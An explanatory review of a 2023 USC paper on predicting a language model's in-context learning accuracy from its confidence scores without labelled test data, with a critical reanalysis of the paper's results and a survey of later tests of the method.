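# Robin Jia on estimating language model accuracy without labelled test data

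## The problem and the proposed method

A large language model produces text by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In-context learning means getting the model to do a task by showing it a few solved examples in the prompt, without retraining it. For example, someone who wants to sort legal complaints by type can paste four sorted complaints into a prompt, add an unsorted fifth, and read the model's answer. This takes minutes and requires no knowledge of how to train a model.

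In-context learning also fails on some tasks, and people are not good at guessing which. The same model may do well on hard trivia and score near zero on simple spelling or text editing. To find out, people ordinarily collect test questions, pay someone to write the correct answers (the labels), and count how many the model gets right. For legal or medical questions, a lawyer or doctor has to write the answers. So the accuracy of in-context learning is hardest to check where labelled data is scarce, which is also where the method appeals most.

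Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, asked whether a language model's accuracy could be predicted without labels. The five authors, Harvey Fu, Qinyuan Ye, Albert Xu, Xiang Ren and Robin Jia, were all at the University of Southern California (USC). The paper appeared in December 2023 in the Findings volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Jia, an assistant professor, leads a USC lab that studies how language models work and whether they are reliable. In March 2023 he received a Cisco research award for work on "estimating capabilities of LLMs". Fu, the first author, was a USC undergraduate and has since moved to a PhD at the University of Chicago. Ren runs another USC lab. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, still give the cost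 of labelled test data as their reason for studying such methods.

Fu and colleagues define the task, accuracy estimation, by what goes in and what comes out. Four things go in:

- a language model;
- a collection of seen datasets, which have correct answers, typically at least 100 each;
- a prompt for the new task, made of a template and a few solved examples;
- the new task's test questions, without answers.

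The output is the estimated share of those questions that the model will answer correctly when given that prompt. The prompt is an input because accuracy can change a lot when someone rewords the template or swaps the examples.

The method therefore needs labels for other tasks, where they already exist, and for the handful of examples in the prompt, but it does not need a labelled test set for the new task. It estimates accuracy on the dataset as a whole and does not show whether any single answer is correct.

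### Scoring each answer

The method starts from a confidence score for every question, computed from the probabilities the model gives its own answer. Fu and colleagues use two formulas for the score, one for each kind of task.

Where the answer must come from a fixed list, such as the options of a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability of the top option divided by the summed probability of all the options:

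$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\hat{y}}}{\sum_{y \in Y} p_{y}}$$

Here $Y$ is the set of options and $\hat{y}$ is the option with the highest probability. The division matters because a model usually gives some probability to tokens that are not options. Suppose it gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and the remaining 0.50 to words like "The". The score is then 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, rather than 0.30.

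Free-text answers have no list to divide by. The score for these is the summed negative log-likelihood of the tokens the model wrote:

$$s(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{y}|} \log p_t(\hat{y}_t)$$

where $p_t(\hat{y}_t)$ is the probability of the token at position $t$. The name "confidence score" is a little unfortunate here, since the formula gives zero for an answer the model was certain of and climbs as certainty falls. (Elsewhere in the paper the authors give the range as running from minus infinity to zero, which is the same quantity with its sign flipped. A meta-model can work with either, provided the sign stays the same throughout.)

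A bigger oddity is that every token adds to the sum, so long answers get high scores even when the model is confident. Ten tokens at a probability of 0.9 each come to about 1.05, and two tokens at 0.6 each come to about 1.02, although most people would call the first answer far more confident. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens, but Fu and colleagues tried it and found that the plain sum worked better. They cut free-text answers off at sixteen tokens, which limits the effect of length. For summaries or essays, the sum would partly measure how much the model wrote.

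Both formulas require the model's probabilities. Fu and colleagues describe their approach as applicable to any pre-trained language model, but that depends on whether the model's owner gives users access to these probabilities. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most closed models, including GPT-5, do not expose their logits, the raw scores used to calculate the probabilities. That study instead asked models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Such ratings are not probabilities, so a meta-model fitted to probabilities could not simply use them as input.

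### From scores to a prediction

A dataset of a thousand questions now has a thousand scores, and another dataset may have a hundred. To make them comparable, the method sorts each dataset's scores from lowest to highest and takes a fixed number of evenly spaced percentiles, interpolating where a percentile falls between two scores. These percentiles form the dataset's confidence profile. Fu and colleagues used 20 percentiles for collections with small datasets and 100 for the rest. A profile keeps more information than an average. For example, a dataset where every score is 0.6 has the same mean as one where half the scores are 0.95 and half are 0.25, but their profiles are very different.

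The true accuracy on a seen dataset is known, so each profile can be paired with it. The method runs the language model on every seen dataset under many different prompts, and each combination of dataset and prompt yields one pair. Ten datasets with thirty prompts each would give 300 training examples. These would not be independent, since the thirty examples from each dataset share the same questions, and the meta-model learns about new tasks from the variety of datasets. All the pairs must come from the language model whose accuracy is being estimated, so a new model requires running everything again.

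The meta-model is whatever maps profiles to accuracies, and the authors tried three kinds, all tiny next to a language model.

Nearest-neighbour regression finds the seen profiles closest to the new one and averages their accuracies. A two-layer neural network fits a smooth function from profile to accuracy. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Jia and his coauthors also considered linear models but dropped them because their estimates were much worse. They also tested the language model's internal representation of the questions, averaged over the dataset and compressed, both in place of the profile and joined to it.

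Multiple-choice and free-text tasks need separate meta-models because their confidence scores are on different scales and their measures of success differ. Multiple-choice tasks use exact match, while free-text tasks use an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and each profile has only four percentiles to keep the arithmetic short. The four seen datasets have known accuracies, and the last row is the unseen dataset.

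| Dataset | Confidence profile | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 | 59% | 48% |
| B | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 | 62.5% | 52% |
| C | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.95 | 61% | 50% |
| D | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 91% | 80% |
| New | 0.35, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 61% | unknown |

The straight-line distance from the new profile is 0.07 to A, 0.09 to B, 0.07 to C and 0.66 to D. Nearest neighbours with three neighbours therefore uses A, B and C, and predicts the average of 48, 52 and 50, which is 50%.

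Using the mean confidence as the accuracy estimate would give 61%. Averaging the four known accuracies would give 57.5%, but D raises that average even though the new dataset looks nothing like D.

Judging by the seen datasets, the 61% is too high, because the model's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 11 points on every one of them. The nearest-neighbour rule needed no separate correction for this overconfidence, because it used the model's actual accuracies on datasets with similar profiles, which already reflect the gap. A model's accuracy can therefore be predictable even when its confidence is badly wrong, as long as it is wrong in the same way each time.

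Nearest neighbours predicts an average of accuracies already observed, so in this example its prediction can't fall below 48%, even if the new task is harder than any in the collection.

### Calibration and the rival estimators

Fu and colleagues test the meta-model against the two simple calculations above, which are both serious alternatives. The training-average baseline predicts that accuracy on the new dataset will equal the average accuracy on the seen ones. It ignores the new questions, but it is hard to beat when all the datasets are about equally difficult.

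The mean-confidence baseline predicts that accuracy will equal the average confidence score. This is justified if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the definition standard: of a hundred predictions at a confidence of 0.8, eighty should be correct. If this holds at every level of confidence, the average confidence over a dataset must equal the accuracy. The baseline can also succeed without full calibration, since overconfidence on some questions may cancel underconfidence on others. It is meaningless for the free-text tasks, where the score is a sum of logarithms and the target is an F1 between 0 and 1.

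A language model's calibration depends on how it was trained. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share correct. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the error of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 7 points to 17 once the model was tuned and used in chat format. The error of the smallest Gemma 3 rose from 6 to 42. These figures cover all four options of each question, not only the chosen one, so they do not convert directly into errors of the mean-confidence baseline. Still, they suggest that the baseline is likely to be inaccurate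 for the assistants that most people use.

Temperature scaling tries to repair the confidence scores before averaging them. It divides the model's logits $z$ by a single number $\tau$, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_{\hat{y}} = \frac{\exp(z_{\hat{y}}/\tau)}{\sum_{y \in Y} \exp(z_y/\tau)}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order. With two options at 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 lowers the top one to 0.75. Guo and colleagues found this one-number correction surprisingly effective for image and document classifiers. They fitted it on labelled examples from the same distribution as the test data. A new task has no such examples, so Fu and colleagues instead choose the temperature using mean confidence on the seen datasets. In the invented example, that would probably work about as well as the meta-model, because the model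 is similarly overconfident on all four datasets. The meta-model should do better when the size of the correction depends on the shape of the profile, say 20 points for flat profiles and 5 for steep ones, because a single temperature can do little to capture that difference.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The method chooses a cut-off on a labelled dataset so that the share of confidence scores above it equals the model's accuracy on that dataset. It then applies the same cut-off to the unlabelled dataset and reports the share of scores above it as its accuracy estimate. Garg and colleagues designed the method for classifiers tested on a changed version of the task they were trained on, such as recognising familiar objects in blurred photographs. In that setting,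 its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Applying the method across different tasks is more demanding. Fu and colleagues compute one estimate from each seen dataset and average them. In the example, a cut-off of 0.6 suits A, B and C because two of their four scores are above it, while D needs a cut-off near 0.85. On the new dataset, the first cut-off gives an estimate of 50% and the second gives 25%, so the average over the four seen datasets is 44%. Unlike nearest neighbours, the method cannot detect that D is irrelevant.

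### What the method has to assume

All of these methods except the training average estimate accuracy from confidence, and none uses correct answers for the new task. Garg and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no such method can work for every kind of change in the data. Even complete knowledge of the labelled data and the new, unlabelled inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy unless some assumption fixes how the correct answers depend on the inputs. They construct a case in which two accounts of what changed fit the same unlabelled data perfectly but imply different error rates, so any estimator that is right under one is wrong under the other.

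The meta-model assumes that confidence relates to accuracy on the new task as it did on the seen ones, but this assumption can easily fail. Suppose the new dataset in the example consists of questions about tax law, and the law changes after the language model's training ends. The questions read the same, the language model gives the same answers with the same probabilities, and the profile stays at 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The meta-model still predicts 50% accuracy, but the true accuracy may have dropped to 30%.

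A user can partly test the assumption by hiding the answers to some of the seen datasets and checking how well the meta-model predicts accuracy on them from the others. This gives evidence about new tasks that resemble the seen datasets. For a task unlike any of them, the only direct check is to label some of its questions.

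## The 2023 experiment and what its numbers show

Fu and colleagues tested the method on four language models from Meta: OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, released in 2022, and LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, released in early 2023. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four are base models, without instruction tuning.

The questions came from three collections. The first was MMLU, with each of its 57 subjects counted as a separate dataset. The other two came from *CrossFit* (2021), a large set of language tasks that Ye and Ren had helped to assemble. One consisted of 21 multiple-choice datasets, ranging from school science and algebra to reading comprehension. The other consisted of 13 sets of closed-book questions, in which the model has to give a fact from memory, such as the first pick in the 2011 NBA draft.

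Each model answered every MMLU subject under 150 prompts, which combined 30 sets of solved examples with five templates. Ten of the sets had three examples, ten had four and ten had five. Each model answered each of the other 34 datasets under 60 prompts. That makes 10,590 runs per model and 42,360 observations in all, each covering between 100 and 1,000 questions. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours, an average of 500 per model, though the meta-models needed only an ordinary desktop processor.

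The researchers used five-fold cross-validation to imitate new tasks. They divided each collection into five groups of datasets, trained the meta-model on four, predicted accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the unseen one. This keeps all the prompts for one dataset on the same side of the split, but closely related datasets can still end up on opposite sides. For example, the 21 datasets include the middle-school and high-school levels of one English exam, and two versions of QuaRTz, one with a helpful background sentence and one without. Likewise, when the meta-model predicts accuracy on an unseen MMLU subject, it has always trained on about 45 other MMLU subjects. A user's new task may well be less similar to the training datasets than these unseen ones were.

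### Errors in the twelve settings

Four models and three collections give twelve settings. The table shows the mean absolute error of the best of the three meta-models, using confidence profiles, and of the main alternative methods. The lowest error in each row is in bold. The last column gives the number of labelled test questions that would give a comparably good estimate.

| Collection | Language model | Actual accuracy | Meta-model | Training average | Mean confidence | Temperature scaling | Labels matched |
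|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 31.1% | 5.4 | **5.3** | 5.5 | 5.6 | 32 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 45.5% | **5.0** | 9.9 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 32 |
| MMLU | OPT-6.7B | 26.7% | 3.8 | **3.5** | 8.4 | 3.9 | 32 |
| MMLU | OPT-13B | 26.8% | 4.5 | **4.3** | 6.2 | 4.4 | 32 |
| Other multiple choice | LLaMA-7B | 39.0% | **5.2** | 10.3 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 32 |
| Other multiple choice | LLaMA-13B | 50.3% | 11.0 | 11.4 | **8.6** | 14.0 | 8 |
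| Other multiple choice | OPT-6.7B | 33.2% | **2.6** | 10.7 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 128 |
| Other multiple choice | OPT-13B | 33.7% | **2.5** | 11.5 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 128 |
| Closed-book (F1) | LLaMA-7B | 23.7 | **6.3** | 11.6 | n/a | n/a | 16 |
| Closed-book (F1) | LLaMA-13B | 29.3 | **8.1** | 13.1 | n/a | n/a | 8 |
| Closed-book (F1) | OPT-6.7B | 17.5 | **6.5** | 8.4 | n/a | n/a | 16 |
| Closed-book (F1) | OPT-13B | 19.3 | **5.8** | 18.0 | n/a | n/a | 16 |

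The table leaves out average thresholded confidence, which missed by 20 to 38 points everywhere.

The meta-model beats every rival in 8 of the 12 settings, though two other counts have also been published. The abstract by Fu and colleagues on the Association for Computational Linguistics website gives 7, which is left over from the paper's first version of May 2023. A caption in the paper's appendix gives 9 because it also counts meta-models that use the language model's internal representations, one of which wins on MMLU with LLaMA-7B.

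Two of the eight wins are practically ties, at 5.0 against 5.1 and 2.5 against 2.7. The others are larger. The paper reports an average reduction in error of 23.67% over the eight settings, relative to the best rival in each, but the figures in its table give about 30%. The gap seems to come from a single cell. The average would be exactly 23.67% if the best rival for OPT-13B on closed-book questions had an error of 6.70 instead of 18.00. In the first version, Fu and colleagues printed 6.70 for that setting as the error of average thresholded confidence, directly above an identical figure for the labelled-sample baseline. The appendix of the same version gives 30.34 for the same quantity, so the 6.70 was probably copied by mistake.

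The error of 18.00 for the training-average baseline also looks wrong. OPT-13B's closed-book scores average 19.3 with a standard deviation of 6.3, so a constant prediction would have to be near 1 or near 37 to miss by 18 points on average, and the training average should be close to 19. In the other three closed-book settings, the baseline's error is 1.1 to 1.4 times the standard deviation, which would suggest 7 to 9 points here. The meta-model would still have a lower error, but by a much smaller margin.

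XGBoost alone would have won the same eight settings. Over the eight multiple-choice settings, its error averages 5.1 points, against 6.9 for temperature scaling, 7.7 for mean confidence and 8.3 for the training average. This low average is a better argument for the method than the count of wins, because a user has to pick an estimator before knowing which one will do best.

Even so, temperature scaling may work better than its average error suggests. That average is high mostly because of LLaMA-13B, where scaling raised the error from 5.1 to 14.1 points on MMLU and from 8.6 to 14.0 on the other datasets. The authors searched temperatures from 1 to 3, and a temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, so it is hard to see why a temperature fitted to the seen datasets did so much worse than no scaling. If LLaMA-13B's scores had been left unscaled, temperature scaling would have had an average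 error of 5.15 points, almost the same as XGBoost's 5.08.

### Where the figure of 40 labels comes from

The paper's best-known claim is that the meta-model estimates accuracy as well as labelling 40 test examples per task does. In the labelled-sample baseline, someone labels $n$ questions drawn at random from the new dataset, and the language model's accuracy on those questions is the estimate. Fu and colleagues call this baseline the oracle, although its estimates are rather unreliable when $n$ is small.

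Its error is easy to approximate. If the model's true accuracy is $p$, the accuracy on $n$ random questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard error, so:

$$\text{error} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, with $p = 0.455$ and $n = 32$, this gives 7.0 points, while the paper measured 6.2. The formula probably overestimates because some MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, and 32 is a large share of those.

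Error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many. An estimator whose error falls from 5 points to 2.5 therefore goes from matching about 32 labels to matching about 128, and a couple of very good results can dominate an average of these label counts.

That is what happened here. The authors compared the meta-model with samples of 8, 16, 32 and so on, doubling each time, and credited it with the largest sample it matched. The twelve values are two of 8, three of 16, five of 32 and two of 128. Their mean is 40 and their median is 32. Without the two 128s, the mean is 22. (Rounding down to the nearest sample size makes all of these a little too low.)

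Someone with one new model and one new task would usually find it easier to label 32 questions than to run the model on the seen datasets for hundreds of GPU hours. The method makes more sense for someone who wants to use the same model on many tasks, since those runs are only needed once.

### When the language model is guessing

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% right. The two OPT models score about 27%. When accuracy is this close to guessing, it varies across subjects mostly by chance. On a 100-question test, a guesser with a 27% chance per question has a standard error of 4.4 points. The standard deviations across subjects are 4.4 points for OPT-6.7B and 5.3 for OPT-13B. Some subjects have more than 100 questions, so a few of the differences are probably real, but there is very little for a meta-model to predict, and the training average unsurprisingly does best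 in both settings.

The prompt format may partly explain these low scores. The prompts list lettered options, and the model has to reply with a letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, found that many base models are bad at connecting letters to answers. When they reversed the options in one question about food, GPT-3 still chose A, which now stood for a different food. On a set of science questions, GPT-3 scored 41% when it had to give a letter and 57% when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer. They did not test OPT, but its knowledge may likewise be better than its scores suggest.

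Random guessing may also explain the two most impressive results in the table, the errors of 2.5 and 2.6 points for OPT on the other multiple-choice datasets. Accuracy varies a lot across these datasets, so there are differences to predict, but the number of answer options also varies, which changes the score that random guessing would get.

| Options per question | Datasets | Accuracy from guessing |
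|---|---|---|
| 2 | WinoGrande, COPA, QuaRel, QuaRTz (two versions), definite pronoun resolution | 50% |
| 3 | WIQA, Social IQa, DREAM | 33.3% |
| 4 | SWAG, HellaSwag, RACE (two levels), OpenBookQA, Cosmos QA, ARC, CODAH, QuAIL | 25% |
| 5 | CommonsenseQA, AQuA-RAT | 20% |
| 8 | QASC | 12.5% |

Robinson and colleagues list the number of options for twelve of the 21. *Zero-Shot Learners for Natural Language Understanding via a Unified Multiple Choice Perspective* (2022) gives the number for WIQA and QASC, *Two is Better than Many?* (2022) for SWAG, and *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (2024) for AQuA-RAT and QuAIL. The papers that introduced *QuaRTz* (2019) and *QuaRel* (2018) describe two-way questions. The count of two for definite pronoun resolution is an assumption based on the usual form of such puzzles, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two things.

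Guessing would average 32.3% over the 21 datasets, or 31.4% without the pronoun dataset. OPT-6.7B averaged 33.2% and OPT-13B 33.7%. Pure guessing would also produce the same spread in accuracy across the datasets as OPT-13B, a standard deviation of 12.1 points.

A confidence profile can easily reveal how many options the questions have. The score for a multiple-choice question is the top option's share of the total probability, and the largest of $k$ shares can't be smaller than $1/k$. With two options every score is at least 0.50, while with eight it can be as low as 0.125. A model that is mostly unsure will have many scores just above the minimum. So the meta-model could learn that profiles starting near 0.50 go with accuracies near 50%, and profiles starting near 0.25 with accuracies near 25%. It would then predict the accuracy of a language model that is guessing very closely, without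 learning anything about that model's ability to answer the questions.

The results for temperature scaling fit this explanation. A higher temperature pushes every score towards $1/k$, which is the right estimate for a model that guesses. For OPT-13B, scaling cut the error of mean confidence from 7.1 points to 2.7, nearly as low as the meta-model's. For OPT-6.7B, the error fell from 13.4 points to 4.6.

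That OPT was guessing on every dataset is only an inference, since an average close to chance could also come from scores somewhat above chance on some datasets and below on others. A baseline that predicts an accuracy of $1/k$ for each dataset would be a useful check and needs no labels or confidence scores, but Fu and colleagues did not include one. If its error were also about 2.5 points, the two 128-label results would be little evidence of how well the method works on tasks the model can partly solve.

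### Evidence from above chance

LLaMA-13B's multiple-choice results are the least affected by this problem, at 45.5% on MMLU and 50.3% on the other datasets. The meta-model and mean confidence perform equally well on MMLU, but on the other datasets the meta-model's error is 11.0 points, compared with 8.6 for mean confidence. All three kinds of meta-model have errors between 11.0 and 11.5 points there, about the same as the training average, so the profile adds almost nothing.

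LLaMA-7B scored 39.0% on the other multiple-choice datasets, about seven points above chance, and the meta-model's error was 5.2 points, compared with 6.3 for the baseline. Across the four language models, the meta-model's error on this collection rises with the distance from chance, from 2.5 and 2.6 points for the OPT models to 5.2 for LLaMA-7B and 11.0 for LLaMA-13B. Four models are not many, but this is the pattern one would expect if the number of answer options were much easier to infer from a profile than the model's knowledge. The meta-model also had only 16 or 17 datasets to learn from, and they test quite different skills.

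The closed-book results are better evidence for the method. These questions have no answer options, so there is no chance level to recognise, and the meta-model still does best with all four language models. Excluding the doubtful OPT-13B entry, it reduces the error by 23 to 46%. Apparently the profiles contain some information about how well a model will recall facts.

The meta-model had only two baselines to beat here, though: the training average and average thresholded confidence, and the latter was off by more than 30 points. The meta-model's errors are also large relative to the scores. For OPT-6.7B, it is off by 6.5 points on average, while the mean score is 17.5 and the standard deviation is 5.9. The collection has 13 datasets, several from the same source, so each meta-model learned from only ten or eleven.

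### Features, unlabelled questions and prompts

The authors also tested different inputs to the meta-model. Replacing the confidence profile with the language model's internal representation of the questions raised the average error from 6.3 points to 9.0 across all twelve settings and three kinds of meta-model. Using both gave 7.9. (The paper's text gives slightly lower averages, which match its first version and not the final table.) The difference is clearest on closed-book questions. With so few datasets to learn from, extra features may hurt a meta-model more than they help it.

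For OPT-13B on the 21 multiple-choice datasets, raising the number of unlabelled questions from 200 to 1,000 cut the error from 3.9 points to 2.6. Most of that drop came from the increase from 200 to 400 questions, which cut the error by 0.9 points. Going from 800 to 1,000 cut it by less than 0.1. Varying the number of percentiles in the profile between 20 and 100 hardly changed the error. The number of solved examples in the prompt also made little difference. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, XGBoost's error was 4.9 points with three examples and 5.4 with five.

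Fu and colleagues also tested whether the meta-model could be used to choose a prompt, by picking the one with the highest predicted accuracy. The chosen prompt beat the average prompt in only 7 of 12 settings. On average, it achieved 15.6% of the gain available from the best prompt, so if the best prompt were five points better than the average one, the chosen prompt would be about 0.8 points better. Choosing a prompt is much harder than telling an easy dataset from a difficult one, because prompts for the same dataset often differ by only a few points, which is less than the meta-model's typical error.

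### Limits the authors state

According to the abstract, no existing approach is accurate and reliable in every setting. Jia and his coauthors offer their 42,360 observations as a benchmark for others to improve on.

They tested no model above 13 billion parameters, for lack of computing power, and no model with restricted access, such as GPT-4. They also left out instruction-tuned models, because such models might have seen the test datasets during tuning and because tuning can damage calibration. The first reason is a sensible precaution, but leaving these models out means that the 2023 results do not cover the kind of model that most people now use. The experiment does not show whether a tuned model's confidence is wrong in a similar enough way on every task for a meta-model to correct it.

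All 13 free-text datasets have questions with short factual answers, and the authors warn that their findings might not carry over to summaries or long-form answers.

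## Later tests by other researchers

The most direct later test of the confidence profile is AEBench, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues published in March 2026. It compares twelve estimators on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, which is a type the 2023 experiment did not include. The model answered 10,000 questions from each of ten datasets, with no solved examples in the prompt. Seven datasets have fixed answer options, and the other three require a short answer from a passage.

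Five of the estimators are simple calculations, such as the training average. Each of the other seven, including the confidence profile, gives a meta-model one kind of feature. The confidence profile uses only the top answer option, while four features added by Hu and colleagues measure uncertainty across all the options. One is entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and largest when it spreads the probability evenly.

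The table gives average errors over the ten datasets as fractions, so 0.0350 means 3.5 percentage points.

| Estimator | Meta-model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Training average | none | 0.0350 |
| Average thresholded confidence | none | 0.0438 |
| Temperature scaling | none | 0.1921 |
| Mean confidence | none | 0.2866 |
| Confidence profile | nearest neighbours | 0.0341 |
| Confidence profile | XGBoost | 0.0355 |
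| Confidence profile | linear regression | 0.0388 |
| Confidence profile | neural network | 0.0970 |
| Best single feature (three tied) | linear regression | 0.0340 |
| Best combination of features | linear regression | 0.0336 |

The best single feature beats the training average by a tenth of a percentage point. (The paper's text gives this feature's error as 0.340, a misprint for the 0.0340 in the table.) The best combination does slightly better, but Hu and colleagues tried 120 combinations, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

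### Why the margins are so small

In this test, the meta-model learns from some of a dataset's questions and predicts accuracy on others from the same dataset, so batches of questions differ mostly by chance. If a batch has 100 questions and the model gets 65% right overall, the sampling formula from the 2023 experiment gives an error of $0.8\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/100} = 0.038$, close to the training average's error of 0.037 on the seven fixed-option datasets. The batch size is a guess that fits the errors, but if it is roughly right, other methods have very little room to improve on the training average.

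A batch with easier questions tends to get more confident answers. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, the confidence profile with nearest neighbours cut the error from 0.0339 to 0.0266, and entropy with linear regression cut it to 0.0234. On the three passage datasets, no method improved much on the training average.

The neural network's poor results seem to reflect a failure of training more than a weakness in the features. With most features, its error almost exactly equalled the accuracy it was supposed to predict (0.86 on CosmosQA, where the language model scored 0.857), so it must have been predicting about zero. With the confidence profile, its error was large on only two datasets and averaged 0.041 on the other eight.

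Mean confidence has an average error of 0.2866, but the three passage datasets, where it is meaningless as an estimate of accuracy, inflate that figure. On the seven fixed-option datasets, the error averages 0.197. Temperature scaling removes about two thirds of this error, reducing it to 0.063, although Hu and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling can't repair the model's overconfidence well.

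### Training on one dataset and predicting another

Hu and colleagues then trained on one dataset and predicted accuracy on a different one. For each of 48 pairs, they report the lowest error any estimator achieved. The confidence profile was not the best estimator for any pair. The best estimator varies from pair to pair, so a user who had to choose one in advance would get larger errors than those reported.

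| Trained on (score) | Predicted (score) | Difference in score | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA (0.857) | HaluEval summarization (0.607) | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| SQuAD v2 (0.944) | TriviaQA Wikipedia (0.656) | 0.288 | 0.262 |
| CosmosQA (0.857) | MMLU (0.613) | 0.244 | 0.037 |
| IMDB film reviews (0.657) | Amazon reviews (0.621) | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| MMLU (0.613) | HaluEval summarization (0.607) | 0.006 | 0.039 |

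The paper describes the first two rows as increases in error of 740% and 746%. The errors in those rows are about 7.4 times the best same-dataset errors on the same targets, so these percentages are probably ratios, and the increases are closer to 640%.

Hu and colleagues point out that errors stay low between similar tasks, such as the two sets of reviews. But the model scored about the same on both, so assuming equal accuracy would have worked just as well. The error is also low between MMLU and the summarization set, which have little in common except the model's score. From CosmosQA to the summarization set, no estimator did better than assuming equal accuracy. The result for CosmosQA and MMLU is more encouraging, because average thresholded confidence estimated accuracy to within 4 points even though the model's scores differ by 24.

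In the 2023 design, the meta-model was trained on at least ten datasets and predicted accuracy on a new one. The first AEBench test is easier than this. The transfer test is harder, because all the training accuracies are near 0.86 when the meta-model is trained only on CosmosQA.

### A closer match to the 2023 design

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) came closer to that design in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, though they were studying a different problem. (The first author is Kevin Ren, not the Xiang Ren of the 2023 paper.) They turned table rows into text and asked four instruction-tuned models to predict the value in a hidden column, such as whether a survey respondent has diabetes. By hiding different columns, they made 316 tasks from 31 datasets.

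They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72 across tasks, scoring above 0.9 on some and no better than guessing on others.

The most useful simple measure was the standard deviation of the model's probabilities across rows. A model that can't do a task often gives nearly every row the same probability. On the 31 original tasks, the standard deviation explained 60.5% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUC and 27% of the variation in Llama 3.1's. Asking a model to predict its own performance was less informative, and useless for the smaller models.

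Testing the model on other columns of the same table didn't help either. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. Someone assembling seen datasets for a meta-model can't assume that tasks on the same subject will be equally hard.

Ren and colleagues then tested a method very close to the 2023 one. They summarised each task's probabilities as 201 percentiles, trained XGBoost to predict AUC, and kept each dataset's tasks together when splitting the data. Predicted AUC rose clearly with actual AUC, and for Llama the relationship was tighter than with the standard deviation alone. This result is probably the best independent support for the idea behind the confidence profile, because the test covered newer, instruction-tuned models and far more tasks than the 2023 experiment.

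However, this evidence is about AUC rather than accuracy. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, so a model that overstates every probability can have a perfect AUC and poor accuracy. The distributions of probabilities associated with success also differed between models. On the tasks each did well, GPT-4o-mini's probabilities were bunched near 0 and 1, while Llama's were spread widely. This difference supports training a separate meta-model for each language model.

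The researchers recommend such predictions for screening tasks, but still advise checking on labelled data before consequential use. The average AUC was 0.84 on tasks where GPT-4o-mini's standard deviation was at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 overall.

### Confidence after further training

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that reinforcement learning from human feedback harms calibration, as instruction tuning does. They checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Without these figures, users can't look up how far to trust a new model's confidence.

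A meta-model can still work if the miscalibration is consistent across tasks. The models that Ren and colleagues tested were badly calibrated, with median calibration errors of 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama, but their probabilities helped predict which tasks they could do.

Long reasoning is a more serious problem. A model that has just written a page arguing for option C will give C a high probability, whether or not the argument is sound. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning as ways to train models to reason and then decide. In its experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy more but left the model overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration. The paper attributes the overconfidence to the answers sampled from the base models. Those answers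 already had very high probabilities on the final token, and reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces.

No meta-model can correct for this in extreme cases. Suppose every score is 0.99 on two datasets, but the model is 90% accurate on one and 50% accurate on the other. The two profiles are identical, so the meta-model must give both datasets the same estimate.

One proposed fix, *BaseCal* (2026), recalibrates the tuned model without labels by using signals from the base model, the version before further training. This requires access to the base model, which companies often keep private.

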